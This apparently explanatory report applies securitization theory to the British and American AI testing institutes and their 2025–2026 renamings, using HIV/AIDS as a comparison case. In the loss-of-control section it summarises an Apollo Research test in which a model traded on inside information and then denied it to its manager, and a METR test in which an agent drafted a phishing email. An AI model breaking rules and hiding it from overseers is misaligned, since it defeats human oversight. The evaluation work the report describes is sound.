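# Securitization theory and the casting of AI safety as national security

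## What do "safety" and "security" mean in government work on AI?

Securitization theory, from the field of international relations, explains how people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival, grave enough to justify measures outside normal politics. This report applies the theory to artificial intelligence, focusing on two small offices that the British and American governments have run since 2023. The offices examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, for dangerous abilities. Each was originally called an "AI Safety Institute". In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the names, and Britain replaced it with "security".

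People who care about AI safety disagree over whether treating it as a matter of national security helps the work. Some hope the label will bring money, staff, access to secret information and ministers' attention, while others fear that military and intelligence priorities will then decide what testers study, publish or act on. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a similar dispute over a request that the center's officials report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that politics would influence the findings, while others argued that being closer to the president could bring prominence and perhaps funding. The critics were concerned about deference to the technology industry, however, so their objections are not evidence that the armed forces would control the work.

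In ordinary English, safety means protection from any harm, including accidents, while security implies an adversary. At an airline, checking planes for metal fatigue is safety work and searching luggage for bombs is security work. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), a post by an advocacy group, applies this distinction to AI and adds that Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both. Anyone translating a Chinese policy paper on AI into English therefore has to choose between the two words, and choosing "security" can suggest an adversary that the original didn't mention.

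"Security" also has two meanings in this field. It can refer to computer security, which protects a system from intruders, or to national security, which protects a state. A thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour) has broken the developer's computer security, whether or not any country is worse off. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper from the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), put both safety and security "in scope" fifteen months before the institute was renamed the AI Security Institute. In October 2026 the institute's website still described its goal as AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial".

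### Misuse, loss of control and social harms

The founding paper sorts the dangers of advanced AI by how the harm happens, which is more useful here than the contested words "safety" and "security".

Misuse is harm caused by people who use an AI system to attack, defraud or build weapons. In late November 2026 a cyberattack forced services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the attack was "enabled using AI tools", according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Investigators had not yet identified the culprit. "Security" fits this case because there is an attacker and the target is part of the state. The word fits other misuse less well. For example, a swindler who uses a chatbot to write convincing emails is an adversary to his victims, but most countries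 leave such fraud to the police.

Loss of control is harm caused by an AI system that acts outside what its developers or users intended and cannot readily be stopped. The AI Safety Institute (2024), in an account of its approach to evaluations, described an early demonstration by Apollo Research, a British firm that tests AI systems. The researchers had a language model manage a fictional company's share portfolio. They made clear that insider trading was illegal, sent messages suggesting that the company might go bankrupt, and then had a "colleague" pass on a tip about a coming merger. The model bought the stock 70% of the time. When its "manager" asked whether it had used inside information, it frequently denied it, and its private notes contained reasoning in favour of the denial. The demonstration illustrates that loss of control is hard to manage when a system breaks the rules and its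 output hides this from the person in charge. The test took place in a toy text environment, and the institute warned that a single demonstration gives no estimate of how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

By late 2026, the UK institute had told the prime minister in a letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though it stressed that this remained highly uncertain. The Straits Times quoted the letter in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

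There is no human enemy in such a case, so "security" needs a broader meaning. One option is to treat the AI system itself as the adversary, because a machine whose outputs deceive its overseers resembles an infiltrator. Another is to define security by the damage done. The Center for AI Policy points out that a malfunctioning system in an electricity grid, a financial market or a battlefield could do devastating harm without any ill will. Both options have drawbacks. The first encourages a search for hostile intent where the cause may be a badly chosen training objective. The second covers nearly any large accident, so "security" comes to mean little more than "serious". The same post compares an exclusive focus on misuse to checking the pilot and ignoring the aeroplane. The comparison is fair as far as it goes, since vetting users and inspecting the system are separate jobs.

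Social harms, which the founding paper calls societal harms, arise as AI spreads through ordinary life. They include discrimination, manipulation, damage to privacy and loss of trust in institutions. In an early example from the UK institute, staff wrote profiles of teenagers and had a language model, in the role of a friend, recommend a career to each. For a teenager with affluent parents and an interest in French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. For a teenager with the same interests but less affluent parents, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74% of the time.

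This case involves no attack and puts no state in danger. If people follow the advice, the harm is a loss of earnings and standing spread thinly over many of them. Large-scale discrimination arguably weakens a society, but counting it as a security problem would stretch "security" to cover most of social policy. The word applies more easily when a foreign power is involved. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the center's tasks the study of "malign foreign influence" arising from the use of adversaries' systems. Under that wording, the center could study slanted answers from a rival country's model, but would need some other justification to study equally slanted answers from an American one.

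### What a model evaluation is

Both bodies work mostly through evaluations, which are structured attempts to find out what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. An evaluation has four steps.

Testing begins when the developer grants access to the model, often before the public release. The UK institute cannot test everything, so it picks models by their likely risk, based on factors such as how much computing power went into training and how widely the developer plans to offer the model. The results depend on which version the testers receive. In TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish report from December 2026 on the institute's cyber test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre stressed that the tested models lacked the barriers against cyberattacks that public versions have. Such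 a test measures the model's underlying ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get out of it.

The simplest tests are sets of questions with known answers. The UK institute found that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between the models of 2021 and those of 2023. In red-teaming, experts try to break a model's safeguards. Uplift studies measure how much further a person gets towards a harmful goal with the model than with existing tools such as a search engine. In agent tests, the model is given tools and a goal and has to work through the steps itself. In one that the research group METR ran before the Bletchley summit, an AI agent had to steal a student volunteer's login details. It made a plan, researched the student and drafted a deceptive email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from. Outside firms also write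 tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of tests that the company Scale AI made with the American body to help agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models.

The evaluators then score the results, but a score means little without something to compare it with. For an early study of cyberattacks, the security firm Trail of Bits split an attack into separate tasks and had experts judge a language model's performance on each against that of specialists. The study had no group of novices working without AI, so it could support only the cautious conclusion that models *may* help a beginner with a limited number of tasks. Evaluators can also measure how much time and money a model needs. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the institute's hardest cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50, though the staff had expected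 the test to stay useful for months. Failures are harder to interpret than successes, because a model that fails may have lacked the ability, or its testers may not have found the right way to draw it out. The founding paper had already named this "evaluation-capability gap" as a research problem.

The last step is to report the results to the developer, the government or the public. The UK institute publishes only a selection of its results. It withholds proprietary, sensitive and national-security material, and keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. In the Astra case, the prime minister had the findings before he spoke about AI on Monday 30 November, and the public got them the next day. Some secrecy is therefore part of the work whether it is called safety or security, though how much is needed depends on the subject. The institute could publish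 its figures on career advice without helping anyone make a weapon, but not the details of a chemical-weapons test.

### Why governments set up testing institutes, and what powers they have

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration, and eleven countries and the leading AI companies agreed to work together on safety evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. UKAuthority's *UK government launches AI Safety Institute* reports that participants also aimed to build testing capacity in the public sector and to examine models before and after deployment.

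DSIT's founding paper gave several reasons for testing AI models inside government. Most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, there was no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Ministers could hardly regulate a technology that their officials did not understand. The paper also argued that only governments can run evaluations on national-security questions, because these require "access to very sensitive knowledge". This last argument is about competence, so it supports a role for security agencies in testing for, say, biological weapons, but not obviously in testing for bias.

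The UK institute grew out of an existing taskforce. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the institute would keep the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while the department would keep the work of finding uses for AI in public services. The United States and Singapore set up testing bodies at about the same time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that ten countries besides Britain had similar bodies by November 2026.

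Neither the British institute nor its American counterpart licenses AI systems. DSIT wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. The American body makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations and helps industry write voluntary standards. Its list of tasks includes no power to block a product. The Associated Press contrasted this with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and prescribes national standards.

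Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the UK institute also has no legal power to compel access to models and relies on the goodwill of the companies. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and access took 17 days to return. A body with so little legal power depends on companies being willing to cooperate and politicians being willing to listen, so how a government describes its purpose can matter more than it would for an ordinary regulator.

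### The names, 2023 to December 2026

- **2023, before November.** The British government sets up the Foundation Model Taskforce and later renames it the Frontier AI Taskforce, as the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* recounts.
- **26 October 2023.** The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announces the AI Safety Institute. The government publishes its functions and scope on 2 November, the date of Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a minister's letter to the House of Lords.
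- **November 2023.** The Biden administration establishes the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.
- **14 February 2025.** The UK body becomes the AI Security Institute, a date it gives in a note added to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).
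- **3 June 2025.** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announces that the US body will become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as reported in FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.
- **Autumn 2026.** CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with an executive order that The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) identifies as number 14434 and that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence". The new name is in use by 12 October, the date of the Reuters report in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.
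- **30 November 2026.** The UK body publishes a letter from its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. As December begins, the two bodies are the AI Security Institute and CAISSI.

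## How does an issue become a security issue, according to the Copenhagen School?

A government that puts the word "security" into an office's name may be describing what the office does or changing what it can do. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues at the Conflict and Peace Research Institute in Copenhagen developed a theory of how a word could have the second effect. Other scholars came to call them the Copenhagen School.

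The theory grew out of a debate at the end of the Cold War about what "security" should cover. Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter, describe one camp that wanted to confine the subject to military force and another that wanted to add issues such as poverty, failing states and migration. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), thought the second camp had assumed too quickly that security is a good thing and asked for more of it, until the word covered everything anyone might want from politics. But calling something a security problem puts the state and its defences in charge of it, which Wæver did not think was always an improvement. He asked instead what turns a problem into a security problem.

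Wæver's answer starts from war. A state that loses a war may lose the power to decide anything else, because the conqueror can take over its taxes, courts and schools. The threat of defeat therefore comes before every other question, and a state that faces it has reason to use all its resources. Wæver argued that the same logic can extend to economic or political dangers, provided they could end a state's ability to govern itself. Someone who calls an issue a security issue is claiming this kind of priority for it.

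### Speaking as a way of acting

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people use some sentences to do things instead of describing them. A person who says "I do" at a wedding, names a ship or makes a bet changes something by speaking. According to Stritzel's *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (2007), Austin asked whether the conditions for such sentences to work were in place, not whether the sentences were true or false. For example, an actor who says "I do" on stage does not get married.

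Wæver treated "security" as a speech act. When a state representative applies the word to a development, they claim a special right to use whatever means are needed to block it. Wæver wrote bluntly that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so".

Austin also distinguished what a sentence means, what the speaker does by saying it and what effect it has on listeners. A minister who calls smuggling a threat to national security describes smuggling, claims the right to act against it and may frighten the public into agreeing. Much of the later debate over securitization theory is about whether the minister's claim alone makes smuggling a security issue or whether someone else has to accept it.

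Securitization theory is about how people respond to a possible threat, not whether the threat is real. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an online guide to the theory, gives the example of traffic accidents, which kill far more people each year than terrorist attacks do. Most societies accept the accidents as a fact of life, while governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war. The number of deaths cannot explain this difference in treatment, though that doesn't mean terrorism is imaginary. Similarly, whether an AI model can help someone build a biological weapon is a question for testers. The theory can be used to study how people respond to the test results, and sometimes how they act before there are any.

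Wæver took his main illustration from communist Eastern Europe. For decades the governments there could treat almost any unwelcome contact with the West as a security matter, which gave them a pretext to suppress it. Western politicians who favoured détente tried to reassure these governments so that they would have fewer excuses to invoke security. In 1989 invoking it stopped working. Wæver argued that the ruling elites had lost faith in their own account of the world, and when the crisis came nobody wanted to be the one who called the others to order. He admitted that this surprised analysts like him, although he had written earlier that year that the most interesting thing about a speech act is that it might fail. A government that stakes its authority on stopping one challenge and fails may lose much more than that one contest.

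He had doubts about extending the idea to the environment, because pollution is mostly unintended and the field of security had formed around contests of will, in which one side tries to impose itself on another.

### From ordinary politics to emergency

According to the essay, elites and their words had nearly all the power to turn an issue into a security issue. Three years later, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, added more participants and described the process as a sequence of steps.

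The *securitizing actor* declares that something faces a threat to its existence. This actor can be a political leader, bureaucracy, lobbyist or pressure group. The *referent object* is the thing that supposedly faces the threat and has a legitimate claim to survive. It is usually the state, but Critical Legal Thinking also lists an industry, a national or religious identity, a local species and the planet's climate. Scholars speak of macrosecuritization when the referent object is as large as humanity. The *audience* is the people whose acceptance the actor needs, such as a parliament, the public or other officials. *Extraordinary measures* are steps that break the rules or procedures that normally bind the government.

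The book also places every issue on a scale from non-politicized to politicized to securitized. A country's drinking water is non-politicized while nobody in public life discusses it. It becomes politicized once parties argue about the state of the pipes and ministers set aside money to replace them, and the usual rules of budgets, votes and court challenges apply. Suppose the interior minister then announces that foreign agents are poisoning the reservoirs, that the nation may not survive, and that the police must be free to detain suspects without charge. If the relevant audience agrees, the issue is securitized. The book calls the return to ordinary debate desecuritization and generally favors it, though one can use the theory without sharing that preference.

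The minister's announcement by itself is only a *securitizing move*. If parliament refuses the powers, the move has failed and the water supply remains a matter of ordinary politics, however alarming the speech was. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction for students, stresses that securitization takes much more than "saying security". It is easy to mistake a move for a completed securitization, because speeches are public and quotable while acceptance is often neither. A move succeeds when the audience accepts it, even if the policy that follows does nothing to avert the danger.

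Stritzel quotes three conditions from the book that make a securitizing move more likely to succeed. First, the speaker has to follow the "grammar of security", which means claiming that survival is at stake, that this problem comes before all others and that time is short. Second, the speaker's position matters. A warning about the reservoirs carries more weight from the head of counter-intelligence than from a member of the public. Third, some threats are easier to present in this way than others. People will find the minister's story more plausible if enemies have poisoned their country's wells before.

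### Do the words do the work, or the listeners?

Stritzel found an inconsistency within a single page of the book. The page describes securitization both as a process in which people build a shared understanding of a threat and as an act that the utterance itself completes. Stritzel regards these as two different theories. The audience has no role if saying "security" is enough, but if the audience must agree, the speaker has only made a proposal.

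Thierry Balzacq, one of the theory's best-known revisers, argues that securitization depends on the audience and the context. He calls it a "situated interactive activity" (quoted in Baele and Thomson). Circumstances help determine who can speak credibly about danger and what listeners understand by the word. A minister might give the same speech in a quiet year and in the week after a bombing, and get different responses. The Copenhagen School can reply that a powerful speech sometimes changes the circumstances, and can even give its speaker an authority he did not have before. That surely happens, but a theory based only on the speech cannot explain why it worked on one occasion and failed on another. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) note in their survey of the research, *'Securitization' revisited*, that Wæver himself accepted that an argument can be powerful in one period and absurd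 in another.

Giving the audience more weight makes it more important to know who the audience is, and the 1998 book offers little help with this. Mark Salter, another critic, divides listeners into popular, elite, technocratic and scientific audiences, each with its own expectations, so a claim that persuades a crowd may not persuade a committee of engineers. Paul Roe distinguishes moral support from formal support, the vote or mandate a government needs in order to act. In his example, Tony Blair lacked the public's moral support for joining the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but Parliament gave its formal agreement and Britain went to war. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka therefore advise looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose consent empowers somebody to act.

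Even then, acceptance can be hard to detect. One proposal is to treat a change of policy as the sign of it, but if that change is the only evidence that the audience agreed, the agreement can't also explain the change. Silence can also mislead. Stritzel asks what it would mean for an audience to accept a dictator's claim. Lene Hansen, who works close to the Copenhagen School, points out that some people in serious danger, such as women at risk of honour killings, cannot safely speak about it, so researchers who begin with speeches may never notice them.

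### How exceptional does a measure have to be?

The Copenhagen School also left it unclear whether securitization requires anyone to break a rule. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, compares conflicting passages of the 1998 book. In one, securitization has three parts, and the last involves breaking free of rules. In another, a government does not have to adopt an emergency measure, and the existential threat only has to gain enough resonance to make one legitimate. In Floyd's reading, acceptance makes an issue securitized, but "success" also requires the extraordinary measure. Most summaries of the theory, including E-IR's, treat an issue as securitized once the threat is accepted. It seems clearer to use that definition and ask separately whether a rule was broken, because a parliament can agree that the nation is in mortal danger and then do nothing unusual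 about it.

Democracies pose a further difficulty because their leaders seldom set the law aside. Instead, the legislature usually passes a new law that spells out what the government may do. Floyd therefore counts three kinds of measures as exceptional in a liberal democracy: new laws that are acceptable only because of the threat, emergency powers, and the use of the existing security apparatus on an issue it has not handled before. The third kind matters most for small technical offices, because a government can bring intelligence officers into a field that is new to them without passing a law or declaring an emergency.

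Salter sets a stricter standard: the government must gain new executive powers, and a proposal to continue existing policy is not enough. Floyd would drop both the audience and the requirement that the threat be existential. For her, securitization succeeds when someone identifies a threat that justifies a response, a relevant agent then changes what it does, and the person who raised the alarm justifies the change by pointing to that threat. She argues that a theory which treats security as whatever people make of it should not let academics overrule the officials who make it.

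Floyd's test is practical because researchers can use speeches and records to check whether a case meets it. But the test is very easy to pass. A case arguably qualifies if a minister cites a foreign threat and then makes a minor administrative change, such as moving two officials to a different office. If such cases count, researchers will find securitization nearly everywhere.

Olaf Corry instead suggested calling unexceptional measures *riskification*, which means treating an issue as a risk to govern over the long term through programmes that make the referent object less vulnerable. A government that feared the poisoning of its reservoirs might fit sensors, train inspectors and keep a reserve supply, without having to defeat an enemy or suspend a right. Floyd rejects the category because it lets the analyst decide that officials are doing "risk" when they believe they are doing security.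 The objection has some force, but so does the distinction, because sensors and detention without charge affect people very differently, whatever officials call them.

### Security without speeches

Scholars in what is often called the Paris School, centred on Didier Bigo, look for securitization in the daily work of police officers, border guards, intelligence officers and others whose job is to deal with danger. They use the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of a "field", a social space whose members compete for resources such as money, rank and expertise but share interests and ways of seeing the world. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka give the fullest account of the implications of this approach.

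People in the security field claim to know more about threats than outsiders do, which helps them take on more problems. In Europe, they came to treat migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking as connected parts of a single problem, which Bigo calls a "security continuum". The same officials dealt with asylum seekers and terrorists, and this was enough to link the two groups without any leader declaring them alike. Academics and other experts often join the field too, which gives its conclusions scientific authority.

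Tools can have a similar effect. Balzacq, who does not fit neatly into one school, studied the European Union's systems for exchanging security information. As the databases became interoperable, the reach of the security field grew, and some of the staff who used them began to become security professionals. Jef Huysmans argues more broadly that computer networks and scientific data often shape an issue before politicians frame it. Baele and Thomson add that border fences and the creation of specialist institutions can also make an issue look like a security threat without anyone saying it is one.

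In a reply to Huysmans, Wæver objected that this line of research has no clear way to tell whether a new practice is security at all if security no longer takes the form of an existential threat that licenses exceptional action. Researchers can partly answer him by looking at who does the work. If intelligence officers take over a task from health inspectors, for example, the staff list will show the change. The objection still stands when the same people go on doing slightly different work.

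Research using all these versions of the theory has mostly examined securitizations that succeeded, so less is known about attempts that failed. A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, made the related criticism that the theory describes a process but falls well short of a full account of causes. The theory can help an observer describe what happened after a minister spoke, but it is much less useful for predicting whether the next minister will be believed.

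### What a new name on the door could mean

Suppose a government renames an agency and puts "security" in the title. Someone applying the 1998 book would start with the announcement and check whether anyone claimed that the country, or something else of great value, might not survive, and whether anyone asked permission to break the rules. Without such claims, the new name is at most a small part of a securitizing move.

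An analyst following Balzacq's approach would study the audience and timing of an office's renaming, including what had happened in the months before and how the audience would have received the new name two years earlier. The audience's consent is awkward to judge, because a minister can often rename an office without a vote, and the absence of opposition may show only that nobody had to be asked.

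A researcher in the Paris tradition would pay little attention to the agency's new name and would examine its job advertisements, security clearances, budget and the distribution list for its reports. She might find that intelligence staff joined long before the name changed, or that they never joined. Floyd would ask whether anyone now behaves differently and gives the threat as the reason, while Salter would ask whether anyone has gained a new power. The same renaming could easily pass one of these tests and fail the others.

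### Five questions

The disputes make a single yes-or-no verdict unreliable, so it is more useful to put five separate questions to any case:

1. Who speaks?
2. What do they say is under threat, and from whom?
3. Who must accept the claim before anyone can act on it?
4. Which rule does the government break or change?
5. Which routines change, in staffing, budgets, data and reporting?

Some European governments have tried to present migrants as a threat to national cohesion, culture and welfare systems, as Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka note. Police and border services have also shaped the issue, largely through their work. The supposed threat is to a way of life more than to a territory, and it comes from people who mostly have no hostile aim. European migration policy therefore differs from the contest of wills that Wæver had in mind.

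Whose acceptance counts depends on the measure. A new border law needs parliament's approval, and a government seeking re-election will also want voters' moral support. Connecting two databases may require only the consent of a few ministries and agencies, which most citizens will never hear about.

The evidence of securitization is weakest on the question about rules. Tugba Basaran studied airport waiting zones, where border police can hold arriving foreigners whom the state has not admitted. She found that governments often use ordinary legislation to create such arrangements, even though they look like exceptions to the normal protection of the law. Floyd cites Bigo and Huysmans, among others, for the view that the securitization of migration did not lead to exceptional policies.

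The routines, however, changed a great deal. Officials linked their databases, and the same services came to handle asylum alongside terrorism and drugs. If securitization required a broken rule, Europe would not have securitized migration, even though security professionals were dealing with it every day. Conversely, a leader can warn of national extinction and win a standing ovation while the officials concerned carry on as before.

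## When, if ever, is securitization justified?

Showing that a government has securitized an issue does not show that it was wrong to do so. Wæver thought securitization was usually wrong and preferred desecuritization, as do many scholars who took up his theory.

### Why Wæver preferred ordinary politics

Wæver worried most about democracy. His list of the "inevitable negative effects" of securitization includes "the narrowing of choice" and "the empowerment of a smaller elite". Floyd quotes it in *Symposium introduction*, which opens a set of essays on her book *The Morality of Security* (2019).

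An emergency narrows choice because it leaves little time for argument. A parliament discussing flood defences can call engineers as witnesses, send the bill back and change its mind a year later. If its members believe the country may not survive the month, they are more likely to pass whatever the government has drafted. Ministers, police and intelligence officers usually gain power as a result. They also hold the secret information behind the alarm, so outsiders can't easily check it.

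Wæver's doubts about treating the environment as a security issue suggest another drawback of securitization. Officials trained to defeat opponents tend to look for one. If the problem has no opponent, they may cast the people who suffer from it in that role, treating patients as carriers and refugees as infiltrators.

These are good reasons for caution, but they don't show that any particular alarm is false. Ian Loader, a criminologist who contributed to Floyd's symposium, compares securitization with "moral panic", sociologists' term for a burst of public fear out of proportion to its cause. He argues that scholars in both fields tend to assume the fear is excessive and seldom give reasons. Covid-19 made that assumption harder to maintain. Floyd cites the more than five million deaths, and what she regards as the success of lockdowns, as a sign that emergency measures are sometimes permissible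 and perhaps required.

### Floyd's conditions

Floyd took her model from the just war tradition, the centuries-old argument about when a state may fight and what it may do while fighting. War and securitization both involve acts that most people would ordinarily condemn, and her theory covers only measures of that kind. She sets five conditions for starting. The minister who wants to detain suspects without charge because foreign agents are poisoning the reservoirs would have to meet all of them:

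1. *Just reason.* There must be a real threat that is likely enough to destroy a political or social order, an ecosystem, a species or human lives, or to change the essential character of what it threatens. The minister's sincere belief is not enough if nobody is poisoning anything.
2. *Just referent.* The thing under threat must deserve protection. People always do. A state does only if it meets its people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders, so a regime that starves its citizens cannot claim emergency powers to save itself.
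3. *Right intention.* The minister must sincerely mean to protect what she says she is protecting. She fails if she wants the powers in order to lock up the opposition.
4. *Proportionality.* The expected good must exceed the expected harm, and only the good named in the justification counts. Safer water counts, but a fall in burglaries because the police now detain whomever they like does not.
5. *Chance of success.* Detention must promise to work better than milder options, such as guards and sensors.

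The fifth condition is easier to meet than it sounds because it compares a measure's prospects with those of milder options. The philosopher Jessica Wolfendale took it to rule out resistance by groups much weaker than their opponents. Floyd replied that a measure with poor prospects can still meet the condition if the milder options have worse ones.

Three more conditions apply to how a securitization is carried out. The measures must address only the threat that justified them, they must be effective while doing as little harm as possible, and the people who carry them out must respect a limited set of human rights. An unjust securitization must end at once. In a just one, the government must end the measures when the threat has gone, ideally with a public announcement, and should repair the damage so that the emergency does not return.

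A government that meets the five conditions for starting securitization is permitted to act but not obliged to. Floyd's later *When is securitization morally required?* argues that the duty arises when securitization is also the last resort. She doesn't expect many cases to be even permissible. Loader quotes her remark in the book that there may be no real example of a morally permissible securitization.

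Loader raises two practical difficulties with the theory. He doubts that ministers in a crisis will stop to work through a list of principles, and he points out that they often deny they are securitizing anything. Floyd answers the first doubt by pointing to Britain in 2020, where ministers had a fortnight to weigh their reasons between Boris Johnson's first advice that people with symptoms should stay at home and the legal lockdown. She also hopes that journalists and voters will use the conditions to hold leaders to account, as they already do with the rules of war.

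Fiona de Londras, a law professor, raises a problem that seems more serious. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which obliged every member state to change its criminal law to stop the financing of terrorism. Committees, offices and databases followed. Their designers meant these measures to last, so they were not exceptional in the sense of being temporary, and de Londras sees no way to reverse them. It is therefore hard to use a theory of emergencies to judge one of the largest security programmes of the century. Floyd concedes the point and says that securitization without exceptional measures needs its own ethics.

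### Can security be harmless?

Roe objects that Floyd defines security as something bad and then looks for ways to excuse it. He distinguishes three ways of providing security, using the example of a wave of burglaries by disaffected young people. The police can eliminate the threat by arresting the burglars, householders can manage it by fitting alarms and building fences, or the city can change the relationship between the young people and their neighbours by opening youth centres that teach skills for paid work. Only the arrests resemble war, so in Roe's view a theory limited to harmful measures leaves out most of what makes people secure.

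Roe also questions whether emergency law is always bad for democracy. If parliament debates a new power and votes for it, the executive has not bypassed the legislature. Ordinary politics can also produce cruel laws, even when legislators take their time.

Floyd replies that a harmful law passed in the ordinary way is still not securitization, because nobody justified it by pointing to a threat. She accepts that managing a threat can be a form of security, but would class Roe's youth centres as desecuritization. This second point is persuasive. If youth centres count as security policy, securitization need not be negative, but only because the word then covers most of what a city council does. Roe's argument about parliament withstands her criticism better. It is a reason to judge a measure by who approved it and what it does to people, and to give less weight to whether a minister called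 it security.

### Riskification

Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, classes the gentler measures as riskification rather than securitization. Securitization targets the direct cause of a harm, such as an army about to invade, while riskification targets the conditions that make a harm possible.

Suppose a country buys most of its gas from one unfriendly neighbour. A government that securitized the supply might seize the neighbour's pipeline company, threaten retaliation and let ministers override contracts. A government that riskified it would build storage tanks, connect its network to a second supplier and require gas companies to hold reserves. The tanks help whether the gas stops because of a hostile decision, a broken compressor or a very cold winter, so the government does not need to establish anyone's intentions first. Actual policy can combine the two approaches.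 *European Energy Union?* (Judge and Maltby 2017) describes the European Union's energy policy as caught between them.

Riskification has dangers too. *National security risks?*, a study of British strategy documents from 1998 to 2011, reviews the work of scholars who fear that a state worried about countless possible disasters will end up watching everybody. Almost anyone can belong to a "risk group", whereas a threat comes from someone in particular. Precaution can also justify violence. Roe notes that the governments that invaded Iraq in 2003 called Saddam Hussein's weapons a threat, but also argued from risk, saying that such weapons might one day reach terrorists. A risk may also never go away, whereas an emergency is supposed to end, so nobody has an obvious date on which to ask whether the precautions are still justified.

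Britain had some of the tools for governing by risk before it had an office for testing AI. In 2008 it launched a National Risk Assessment, a classified document with a public version, which covers natural disasters, major accidents and malicious attacks together. The study concludes that the language of risk had become significantly more common in British strategy but had not yet transformed what officials meant by security.

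### HIV/AIDS at the Security Council

The global response to HIV/AIDS tested these arguments in practice. Advocates wanted more money and attention from governments, and some thought the word "security" would help them get both.

On 10 January 2000 the UN Security Council met to discuss the effect of AIDS on peace and security in Africa, the first time it had debated a health issue as a security issue. Al Gore, the US vice president, chaired the meeting. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, told the Council that AIDS had killed about ten times as many people in Africa the year before as armed conflict had. Speakers also warned that the disease was weakening armies, civil services and schools, and that states might fail as a result.

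In July the Council adopted Resolution 1308, which stated that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". This is much weaker than claiming that anyone's survival was at stake. Most of the resolution's provisions dealt with peacekeepers, and it encouraged governments to offer their personnel education, treatment and voluntary, confidential testing. It did not require any member state to act on AIDS in the general population, whereas Resolution 1373, adopted fourteen months later, was binding on all of them.

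Spending on HIV in poorer countries did rise. UNAIDS, the UN's joint programme on the disease, estimated that it went from $1.6 billion in 2001 to $8.3 billion in 2005. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria began work in 2002, and in January 2003 President George W. Bush proposed to spend $15 billion over five years on what became PEPFAR, the American AIDS programme. The heads of the Global Fund and UNAIDS, Richard Feachem and Peter Piot, described HIV as an extraordinary threat to national security to appeal to governments' self-interest.

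Stefan Elbe weighed the case for treating HIV/AIDS as a security issue in *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006). He accepted that security language could bring awareness and resources. But it could move the response away from civil society and towards military and intelligence organizations with the power to override the civil liberties of people living with HIV. Governments might treat their soldiers and officials first, since these groups keep the state running. Aid that rested on the donor's national interest could shrink when that interest changed. And describing the illness as an overwhelming threat would undo years of work to persuade the public that people with it were ordinary neighbours and colleagues.

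The fear of coercion was reasonable. From 1986, Cuba confined people who tested positive for HIV to sanatoria, and the United States barred most HIV-positive foreigners from entering between 1987 and 2010. But both policies began long before the Security Council took up HIV, so governments can treat patients as a danger without the language of international security.

Elbe concluded that securitization theory could not resolve the dilemma, though people who knew about it could choose their words more carefully. Floyd's conditions help a little more. AIDS was certainly a deadly threat to individuals, who always deserve protection. But Floyd's condition of right intention requires speakers to be sincere about the particular thing they claim to protect. A campaigner who talks about collapsing armies while caring only about patients fails that condition, even if all the money goes to clinics,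 though some campaigners no doubt believed both arguments. And if the stated aim is to save armies, treating civilians would count towards proportionality only where it helped the armies.

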